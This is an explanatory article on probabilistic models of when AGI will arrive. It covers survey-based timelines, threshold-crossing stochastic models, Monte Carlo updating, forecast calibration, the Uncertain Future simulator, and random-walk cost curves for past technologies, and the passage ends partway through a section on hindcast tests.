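# Probabilistic models for forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive

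## What it means to give AGI a probability distribution over dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Probabilistic models of its arrival use historical data and stated assumptions to estimate the chance that it arrives by 2030, by 2040, much later, or never. Forecasters call the resulting probability distribution a timeline. The models use very different evidence. Some start from beliefs the user enters, while others start from the falling costs of past technologies, thousands of years of economic output, how long other research goals took, estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, or tests of what AI can already do. They all draw on the same few ideas from probability theory.

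### The date as a random variable

The arrival date of AGI, T, is unknown, so a forecaster treats it as a random variable, a quantity with a probability for each value it could take. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that T falls on or before the date t. F(t) never falls as t gets later, and the date at which it reaches 50 per cent is the median.

The hazard rate expresses the same information as the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5 per cent a year. The chance of no event in n years is 0.95ⁿ, so F is 40 per cent after ten years and 64 per cent after twenty. The median wait is about 13.5 years, but the mean is 20 because a minority of very long waits raises it. AGI timelines often have a similar long late tail, which is a good reason to quote medians.

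One can convert cumulative probabilities back to a hazard just as easily. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The pooled answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The chance that this has not yet happened therefore falls from 90 to 50 per cent over twenty years, an average hazard of 2.9 per cent a year.

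Grace and colleagues estimated a whole curve for each person by asking for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitting a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for waiting times) to the three points. They then averaged everyone's curves. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Both formats should produce the same F, but the wait until a 50 per cent chance was 17 years among those who supplied years and 34 among those who supplied probabilities. Respondents evidently do not have a complete F in mind when they answer.

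F does not have to reach 100 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median year of 2050 and a 75 per cent point of 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls in the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast several years too early.

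### What counts as arrival

Forecasters have to define the event before they can assign probabilities to its date. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about two versions of it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

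The 69-year gap is strange because the two events look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to a requirement that AI be economically deployed as well as capable. But respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment can explain the gap only if they disregarded the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suspect framing. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and that the labour question came after a run of questions about particular jobs.

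The definition of HLMI also varies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine-learning researchers, defines it as machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. Sarma and colleagues use the every-task meaning in their summary, but a chapter later they use a much less demanding definition from an older survey, which requires machines to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

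Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing inside the company that built it, spreading into widely used products, and affecting productivity, labour markets or national security, which can each happen at different times. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

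Some modellers forecast narrower milestones instead of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation whose nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. In a 2026 update, the project rephrased the test as whether the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The update also made the project's dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer forecast what will happen if governments slow it down.

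| Milestone | The event |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI, panel version (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panel members agree that a commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
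| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | An AI can fully automate AI research and development |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | An AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI (Sarma and colleagues, after Holden Karnofsky) | AI causes a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution |

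*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats AGI dates as a category error. It argues that a system is general only relative to a chosen spread of tasks and a resource budget, so a date that leaves these out has no formal meaning. This seems right for a bare forecast like "AGI by 2030". The objection is weaker against the milestones in the table, which are at least defined by the kind of work they cover, though "virtually all cognitive tasks" is a rather loose definition.

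### A quantity that climbs to a threshold

Most of the models share a skeleton. Some quantity grows, partly by a steady push and partly by luck, and the milestone arrives when the quantity first crosses a threshold. (Models based on reference classes are an exception. They assign a hazard rate directly.) The quantity might be effective compute, which is the computation that goes into training an AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Because it grows by multiplication, modellers work with its logarithm. Let X be the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, gained since today. Then

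dX = μ dt + σ dW

This is a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes continuously under both a steady trend and random shocks. The drift μ is the average increase in X per year. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks and equals the standard deviation of the change in X over one year. W is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of accumulated small random steps.

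If the threshold is 3 orders of magnitude away, with a drift of 0.5 a year and a volatility of 0.3, the mean wait is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years. Independent shocks add up with the square root of time, so after 6 years X typically deviates from its expected path by about 0.3 × √6, or 0.73 orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that corresponds to a spread of about 1.5 years in the crossing date. The exact formula for the variance of the wait, 3σ²/μ³, gives the same standard deviation. The full distribution, the inverse Gaussian, is slightly skewed towards late dates, with a median of 5.8 years. It gives about a 6 per cent chance of a crossing within 4 years and 90 per cent within 8.

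That spread is process noise, the uncertainty from future shocks that would remain even if we knew every constant in the model exactly. There is also parameter uncertainty, because nobody knows those constants exactly. If the drift might be 0.3 or 0.7, for example, the mean wait is either 10 years or 4.3. If the two drifts are equally likely, the overall standard deviation rises to 3.7 years, and the unknown drift accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance. The mean wait also rises from 6 years to 7.1, even though the average drift is still 0.5, because slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth advances it.

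Parameter uncertainty dominates over long horizons because an error in a fixed parameter pushes the forecast the same way every year. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) splits forecast error into error in the starting state, accumulated random shocks and error in the parameters, and it holds each parameter error fixed throughout a run. In the example, a drift that is off by 0.2 moves X by 0.2t after t years, while the shocks move it by about 0.3√t. The drift error becomes the larger of the two after two and a quarter years.

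Error in the starting state also matters for AGI, because people disagree about how capable present systems are. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update includes a threshold calculation with no noise, which tracks the speed-up that AI gives programmers, minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, guesses that the speed-up is now 2-fold, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. In an internal survey, employees of the AI company Anthropic put their own speed-up at about 4-fold, and starting from there would shorten the time to 13 months.

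### Learning from data, and simulating

Forecasters can use data and Bayes' rule to narrow their uncertainty about a parameter. They start with a prior, the probabilities they give the parameter's possible values before seeing the data. They then multiply each value's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that value is correct. Rescaling the results so they add up to one gives the posterior, the updated probabilities.

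Suppose the drift is again either 0.3 or 0.7, with even odds. If volatility is 0.3 and X grows by 0.6 in a year, that growth is 1.56 times as probable under the fast drift as under the slow one, so the posterior probability of the fast drift is 61 per cent. Four years of growth averaging 0.6 would raise it to 86 per cent, but most of the wait would be over by then.

Most realistic models have no simple formula, so their builders use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain constant, runs the model forward with random shocks, records the date of the crossing, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that cross by a given year estimates F for that year. To update the forecast, the builders can discard the runs that disagree with what has since happened and use the dates from the rest.

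Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, did this with the AI Futures Model in November 2026. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and kept only the simulated histories that matched it. In those histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

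Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, however, that less than three months earlier even the most aggressive of their distributions had given a probability of under 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November. A surprise of that size could be luck, or it could mean that the equations are wrong. If they are wrong, filtering does not help much, because every surviving run follows the same equations. This is structural uncertainty, which cannot be measured by running more simulations of a single model.

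Uncertainty about a model's parameters can be hard to separate from uncertainty about its structure. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling in the length of task an AI can handle comes more easily than the last, so setting it amounts to choosing between two shapes of curve. Forecasters mostly account for structural uncertainty by adjusting their forecasts by hand. For the 2025 version of the model, Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

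### How to tell whether the probabilities are any good

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of x per cent happen about x per cent of the time. We can check forecasts of dates or quantities by finding the percentile of the forecast distribution on which each outcome landed. In the threshold example, a crossing after exactly 4 years lands on the 6th percentile. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, explains how to read a histogram of them. A U shape, with too many outcomes at both extremes, means that the distributions were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. A hump in the middle means that they were too wide. A lopsided histogram suggests bias, and for dates, too many outcomes at high percentiles means that the forecast dates were too early.

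Good calibration is not enough. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that a weather forecaster who only quotes long-run averages can be exactly as well calibrated as one with a perfect model of the atmosphere. They differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their forecasts are. Scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. It penalises false certainty far more heavily. If an event that a forecaster called impossible happens, the penalty is 1 point under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

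Both rules are proper. *Forecast combinations* (2022) defines a proper rule as one that gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the distribution the outcome comes from. If the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent worsens the expected score to 0.25.

AGI, on any one definition, arrives only once, and a single outcome is not enough to check whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Modellers usually use hindcasts instead, fitting the model only to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what came next. For example, a modeller could fit the drift of effective compute to data through 2015, forecast the following years, then repeat the test with data through 2016. These tests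 overlap, and one lucky year for the industry affects several of them, so ten hindcasts from a single series provide less evidence than ten separate forecasts. They also test only the drift and the volatility, because the distance to the threshold can't be tested until a system crosses it.

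## The Uncertain Future, a simulator built from users' beliefs

Without data to fit a model to, a forecaster can still calculate what their beliefs imply about the date of AGI. The Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* was a web application that did this for its users. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the application mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. Users answered nine questions, most of them by adjusting a probability curve on a graph, and the application drew the resulting timeline.

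Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues explained the motive for the simulator in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented at a conference in July 2009. The best-known futurists of the time each described a single future in detail. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, for example, gave ranges of dates for AI without attaching probabilities to them. Rayhawk and colleagues cite psychological research showing that even experts are overconfident about specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Extrapolating a trend avoids that problem, but the trend can break when conditions change. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted every input to be a probability distribution, so that unlikely events would count in proportion to their probability.

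### The questions

The Uncertain Future's milestone is human-level AI, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as AI that is "broadly human-equivalent in its capabilities" and can solve problems, take initiative and achieve goals in the real world about as competently as a person. Such an AI may be worse than people in some domains, and it doesn't need a sense of humour or social common sense. The milestone is therefore less demanding than the HLMI used in the researcher surveys.

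The Uncertain Future's introduction, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if better human brains speed it up. Users could see published opinions next to each question and, for many of them, load a matching curve.

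| Question | Form of the answer | Some of the opinions on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Is non-biological human-level AI possible in principle? | A single probability | 5% (the philosopher John Searle), 90% (the physicist Stephen Hawking) |
| When will Moore's law level off? | A normal distribution over years | Between 2015 and 2025 (Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore), after 2029 (the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger) |
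| How much computing power does a model of the brain need? | A lognormal distribution | About 10^14.5 operations per second (Kurzweil), 10^19.3 (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) |
| How much can the best-funded project spend on computers? | A lognormal distribution | $1 million to $500 million |
| When will we understand the brain well enough to copy it? | A lognormal distribution over years | 2018 (the neuroscientist Henry Markram), 2029 (Kurzweil) |
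| When will AI arrive by some other route? | A lognormal distribution over years | 2050 (Bostrom), 2098 (the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter) |
| How likely are nuclear war and other catastrophes? | Yearly rates for 2010 and 2070 | 1% a year for nuclear war (the engineer Martin Hellman) |
| Will people enhance human intelligence? | Dates, scale and effect | Several methods, chiefly embryo selection |

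Some of the ready-made curves were based very loosely on what the experts had said. Hofstadter had supposed that human-level AI would come eventually and said he would not want to be around for it. The developers turned this into a median of 2098, with a one-standard-deviation range from 2067 to 2136. Users who loaded such a curve might also give it too much weight. The *Frequently Asked Questions* warn about anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number one has just seen, and predict that people who start from the defaults will adjust them too little.

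### Copying the brain

The application treated AI as something researchers could reach by two routes. The first is neuromorphic AI, a software model that copies the human brain in enough detail to reproduce its general intelligence, whether or not the programmers understand how it works. According to *A5 Math*, one of the application's mathematical notes, researchers build it as soon as three conditions hold:

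P(brain-like AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge by t)

The first factor is whether AI is possible at all. The user sets the probability that it is, and within each possible history the answer is the same in every year.

The date of sufficient knowledge follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time has the familiar bell-shaped normal distribution. The developers started the wait in 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the wait in years, then

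P(enough knowledge by t) = Φ((log₁₀(t − 1950) − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* give several reasons for choosing this curve. It has one peak and tapers gradually on both sides. It also suits quantities that are uncertain by factors of ten, and it arises naturally when many independent factors multiply together. The waiting time for AI could well be such a product, but these reasons don't determine how wide the curve should be.

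The developers' curve for Bostrom's view of the other route has m = 2 and s = 0.2, so the median wait is 100 years and the median date is 2050. The curve gives a 31 per cent chance of arrival by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2070. It also puts 13 per cent of its probability before 2010, when the simulated history begins. If we are sure that AI had not arrived by then, we can remove that part and rescale the rest, which lowers the chance by 2030 to 21 per cent.

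Hardware is more complicated because it depends on three quantities. The best-funded project has enough when

computing power per dollar × dollars available > computing power needed

The budget and the need are both uncertain, but neither changes during a simulated history. Dividing the need by the budget gives a threshold, the computing power that a dollar has to buy. Since both quantities are lognormal, the threshold is lognormal too. The logarithm of the threshold has a mean equal to the mean log need minus the mean log budget, and a variance equal to the sum of the variances of those two logarithms.

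Suppose the budget is about $30 million, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and a dollar buys 10¹¹ operations per second in 2030. If the brain needs Kurzweil's 10^14.5 operations per second, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the hardware is almost certainly sufficient. If it needs Bostrom's 10^19.3, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the chance that the hardware is sufficient is 39 per cent. The two central estimates differ by a factor of about 60,000, a gap that would take 24 years to close if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months.

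The budget matters less, but still a good deal. The question's help page, *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?*, suggests about $1 million for computers if funders mostly ignore the goal of general intelligence, and about $500 million if they invest as much as they did in the Human Genome Project. At the same doubling rate, this 500-fold difference is equivalent to about 13 years of progress.

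In the model, computing power per dollar grows exponentially, following Moore's law, then gradually approaches a ceiling. The user gives a normal distribution over the year when growth levels off. The model converts this into a lognormal distribution over the height of the ceiling, because each extra year of exponential growth multiplies computing power per dollar by the same factor. With an 18-month doubling time, a standard deviation of five years in the date becomes a factor of ten in the ceiling. In simulated histories where the ceiling is below the threshold for brain-like AI, the hardware never suffices, so the probability of such AI may never approach 100 per cent, however long one waits.

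### The other route

The second route covers AI that programmers design without copying the brain in detail. *A6 Math* doesn't break this into hardware, money and knowledge. The user simply enters a lognormal distribution for the date. If P is the chance of brain-like AI by some year and Q the chance of AI by the other route, the chance of at least one is

P + Q − PQ

The last term prevents double-counting cases where both routes succeed. The formula is correct only if success by one route doesn't change the probability of success by the other.

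Suppose a user gives a 90 per cent chance that AI is possible, 60 per cent that the hardware will be sufficient by 2030 and 30 per cent that the knowledge will be. Then P = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162. If Q is 0.25, the total is 0.162 + 0.25 − 0.0405, or about 0.372.

The model covers the second route, which includes today's language models, in much less detail. If a user decided that Moore's law would end ten years earlier, the chance of brain-like AI would fall but the other curve would not change. The model also combines the two routes inconsistently. The first question asks whether any non-biological human-level AI is possible, but *A6 Math* applies the answer only to the brain-like kind. Someone who agreed with Searle could enter 5 per cent there and then a 25 per cent chance of AI by the other route, which is contradictory. For the user who answered 90 per cent, the error is small. If the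 25 per cent already allows for AI being impossible, and the two routes are independent only when AI is possible, the total is 0.367 instead of 0.372.

### When hardware and knowledge arrive together

A more serious problem is that the simulator treats hardware and knowledge as independent. The *Frequently Asked Questions* admit this and give an example. If a working model of the brain has to include individual neurons, building it takes more computing power and more neuroscience than if a coarse model is good enough.

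In the example above, independence gives a chance of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 that hardware and knowledge are both sufficient by 2030. If the two instead overlap as much as their probabilities allow, hardware is sufficient in every history where knowledge is. The chance of both then rises to 0.3, the chance of brain-like AI to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the total to about 0.45. At the opposite extreme, hardware is sufficient only in histories where knowledge is not, so brain-like AI does not arrive by 2030 and the total is 0.25. The user's separate answers are the same in all three cases, so they are consistent with any total from 25 to about 45 per cent.

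Dependence probably raises the figure in practice, and the level of detail is only one reason. A user may be too optimistic about technology in general, or science as a whole may move faster or slower than expected. Such errors shift many of the inputs in the same direction. The *Frequently Asked Questions* conclude that the model gives too little probability both to very early dates and to long stagnation. These two errors don't cancel, because they affect different parts of the timeline.

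### Catastrophe and faster research

The developers modelled catastrophe with a hazard rate. *A8 Math* starts with nuclear war on a scale that would seriously set back science worldwide. Users set a central value and a spread for the yearly rate in 2010 and again in 2070, and the model interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. Each simulated history also has a fixed "disaster-proneness" z, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The rate r in year t then satisfies

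log r(t) = m(t) + z × s(t)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for that year. The chance of a war in the year is 1 − e^(−r), and the model averages over all values of z to find the total.

Keeping z fixed lowers the long-run chance of war. A 1 per cent chance of war every year would add up to 45 per cent over the 60 years from 2010 to 2070. Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.2 per cent chance of war each year, or dangerous, with a 1.8 per cent chance. The average in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the 60-year chance is 11 per cent in the safe world and 66 per cent in the dangerous one, for an average of 39 per cent. Each peaceful year is evidence that we live in the safe world, so the expected yearly chance of war falls over time if war does not occur. The model handles other catastrophes in the same way and combines them with nuclear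 war by the P + Q − PQ rule.

Better researchers could bring AI forward. *A9 Math* measures the effect in "research years", the amount of progress that 100,000 ordinary researchers make in a year. If A is the factor by which general methods of enhancement improve everyone's research, the number of research years in one calendar year is

A × (100,000 + extra researcher-equivalents) / 100,000

The extra researchers come from iterated embryo selection, a technique that did not exist. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, fertilise the eggs, select embryos by their genes and repeat the process, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Users estimated when the necessary technology would arrive, how many children parents would conceive this way and how effective these children would be as researchers. The children enter the model's workforce at 20, so a programme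 that began in 2030 would have no effect until 2050.

Suppose that selected researchers are eventually worth 50,000 ordinary ones together, and that other methods make everyone 20 per cent more productive. Each calendar year then counts as 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 research years. The Uncertain Future applies this speed-up to the whole AI timeline. If AI would otherwise have come in 2060, but enhancement has produced ten extra research years by 2050, it comes in 2050.

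This calculation assumes that a million researchers achieve as much in one year as a thousand do in a thousand years. That seems far too generous, since some work has to wait for earlier results. The model also accelerates AI research without changing the speed of enhancement research or the growth of risks, which makes enhancement look safer than it might be.

Each simulated history ends when AI arrives, when a catastrophe happens, or in 2070. *A10 Math* combines the probabilities of the first two, again using P + Q − PQ, to find the chance that at least one has happened. If the chance of AI by 2030 is 37.2 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the combined chance is about 50 per cent.

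The final curve's 37.2 per cent is the chance of AI by 2030 if no catastrophe gets in the way. The chance that AI arrives by 2030 and before any catastrophe is lower. It is at least 0.372 × 0.8, or 30 per cent, which covers the cases with no catastrophe by then. In a further 7 per cent of cases, both happen by 2030, and the formula does not determine which comes first.

### Storylines and disagreements

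Rayhawk and colleagues report that for many users, the storyline they thought most likely accounted for less than half of their total probability. The paper gives no counts, but simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Someone who is 70 per cent confident about each of five independent steps in a story should give the whole story a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent.

The chance of AI may be higher than 17 per cent, because other combinations may lead to the same result. LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, makes this point in its overview of technological forecasting, which credits The Uncertain Future with counting outcomes that can come about in several ways. But the application counts only the ways its developers thought of. The answer depends on the choice of diagram as well as the numbers users enter, since breaking a forecast into many necessary steps lowers the probability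 and adding alternative routes raises it.

Separate inputs also help people find out why they disagree. If Bob expects AI decades before Jane does, they can compare their answers and may find that they differ only on how much computing power a model of the brain needs. That question is more useful to argue about than the dates themselves, because brain research can help answer it. Users can also rely on specialists where they know little, for example by using experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear war while entering their own views on AI.

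The developers did not claim that a timeline assembled from parts is always better than a direct guess. A person's overall impression may reflect information that the questions don't cover. If the timeline and the guess differ, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason may improve both.

### Coherence without data

The probabilities in The Uncertain Future are betting odds, which express how much a user would risk on a claim. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, people whose odds break the rules of probability will sometimes act in self-defeating ways. The application could help them avoid this by multiplying their probabilities correctly. But coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, since two users can obey every rule of probability even if one gives AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 and the other gives it 99 per cent.

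Nothing in the model made these two users' forecasts converge. Historical prices appeared as points on the Moore's law graph, but users were free to ignore them, and the application did not estimate any parameter from data. In Bayesian terms, it turned a prior over the inputs into a prior over dates and never calculated a posterior. The width of the final curve therefore reflected how unsure users felt. The *Frequently Asked Questions* says that people are usually overconfident and recommends widening the distributions, but does not specify by how much.

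Nobody scored the results. Scoring the model itself would have been difficult, because each user produced a different timeline and a bad one might have resulted from the user's inputs. Scoring the inputs would have been easier. In the enhancement questions, for instance, users estimated when sequencing a genome would cost $1,000, and the date at which Moore's law levelled off would also become clearer long before 2070. With a record of users' answers, the developers could have learned whether people's curves were too narrow and how far to widen them.

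### Sandberg's brain emulation model

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built a Monte Carlo model for a similar milestone, whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. According to LessWrong's overview, he derived his timelines from an analysis of prerequisite technologies. His approach resembles the brain-like route in The Uncertain Future, but his dates rest on his study of what emulation requires, while the web application used whatever its users believed.

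Such a study still leaves a great deal open, as the computing requirement shows. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. For the three levels their workshop participants found most plausible, the estimates were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the budget is fixed, the second level becomes affordable 20 years after the first, and the third another 15 years later.

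A Monte Carlo simulation could draw one of these levels at random for each run and then calculate when the hardware becomes affordable. If the other uncertainties were small, the dates would form three separate clusters. The Uncertain Future allows only a curve with a single peak for the requirement, so a user who believed in three distinct possibilities would have to combine them into one peak. A simulation can also easily use the same draw to set the difficulty of the neuroscience, which the web application treated separately.

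### Proposals for models fitted to data

Rayhawk and colleagues called the application an early trial and proposed to build its successors from continuous-time Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a rule that gives the probabilities of each variable once its direct causes are known. In a continuous-time network, the causes set the rate at which a variable changes. For example, a nuclear war might slow progress in neuroscience, while enhanced researchers might speed it up. The Uncertain Future was already a simple network of this kind, with a fixed diagram and few arrows.

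More arrows would help with the independence problem. Suppose a coarse model of the brain and a detailed one are equally likely to be necessary. If a coarse one is enough, the chance of sufficient hardware by 2030 is 90 per cent and the chance of sufficient knowledge is 50 per cent. If a detailed one is necessary, the chances are 30 and 10 per cent. The averages are still 60 and 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, but the chance of having both is now (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.24. The chance of AI by either route rises from 37 to 41 per cent. This approach replaces the arbitrary choice between independence and perfect dependence with an explicit common cause, although someone still has to supply the four new probabilities.

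The proposal could also use historical data. Futurists already used trend impact analysis, in which they fit a curve to past data to project a "surprise-free" future and then adjust it for events that might disturb the trend. Rayhawk and colleagues pointed out that both steps approximate Bayesian inference on a stochastic differential equation. A shared mathematical language would let one group improve the hardware component while another worked on the catastrophe component, and adding decisions to the network would let policymakers compare the effects of different choices. Rayhawk and colleagues acknowledged that computational methods and practical experience were limited.

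A later LessWrong thread, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, was more specific about what the data should be. One comment recommended The Uncertain Future as the most reasonable public tool for extracting a "coherent opinion" about AGI from someone. A note in the thread described the software as "mostly supposed to be a conceptual demonstration". According to the note, a better guide would use past observations more directly, especially through stochastic differential equations for economic development that draw on technology performance curves and learning curves. These equations should allow for uncertainty about both their constants and the present state of the world.

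Users of the web application had to guess when Moore's law would level off and how uncertain to be about it. A model fitted to decades of computing prices would instead estimate the drift and volatility from the record, and a more erratic record would produce a wider forecast. Later researchers built parts of such a model, including random-walk models of technology costs and David Roodman's stochastic equation for world output. Modeling the knowledge needed to copy a brain this way is much harder, because nobody has measured over time how much of it we have.

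## Cost and performance curves of past technologies

The costs of many past technologies fell at fairly steady rates for decades, and researchers have used the records to test how well such trends can be forecast. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Its general form holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, holds that unit cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

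Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost and x the natural logarithm of cumulative production. Without noise, the two laws are

Moore: y = y₀ + μt

Wright: y = y₀ + ωx

where μ and ω are negative if the technology is improving. A μ of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of production multiplied their cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77.

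If cumulative production grows exponentially, x rises by a constant amount r each year and the two laws imply the same trend, with μ = ωr. For transistors, ω was −0.849 and r was 0.582, so ωr was −0.494 a year, close to the measured trend of −0.498. This makes it hard to tell from past data which law is right. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws on a similar collection of technologies, and these two roughly tied for the best forecasts.

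### Moore's law as a random walk

Most earlier researchers fitted Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of cost. In that model, a shortage that raises the price by 20 per cent is a temporary departure, and the price soon returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, let shocks last. Their basic model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where nₜ is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is the random walk with drift introduced earlier, in yearly steps. After the shortage, the next forecast simply starts from the higher price.

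Farmer and Lafond derived how large the forecast errors should be. Suppose a forecaster has a record of m yearly changes. The natural estimate of the drift, μ̂, is their average:

μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m

Only the first and last costs matter, because the ones in between cancel out. The forecast for τ years ahead is yₜ + μ̂τ, while the actual value will be yₜ + μτ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

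error = (μ − μ̂)τ + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The new shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so their sum has variance σ²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/m. The error in the drift comes from past shocks and the rest from future ones, so the two variances add:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

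The τ term is process noise and the τ²/m term is parameter uncertainty. They are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record, half of the forecast's variance comes from error in estimating the trend.

The forecaster also has to estimate σ, and an estimate from a short record may be too low by chance. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. With five yearly changes, the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance is twice what the formula above implies.

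The transistor's cost record, for example, covers 37 yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years the logarithm should fall by 5, so the median forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86, which is a factor of about 2.4 in cost. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the actual fall is between 63-fold and 350-fold. With only five yearly changes, the standard deviation would be 1.31 and the typical error a factor of 3.7, even if the volatility were known exactly.

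### Thousands of hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including DRAM memory chips, solar modules, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. At each possible date, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts. The main tests used the 6,391 forecasts for 20 years ahead or less.

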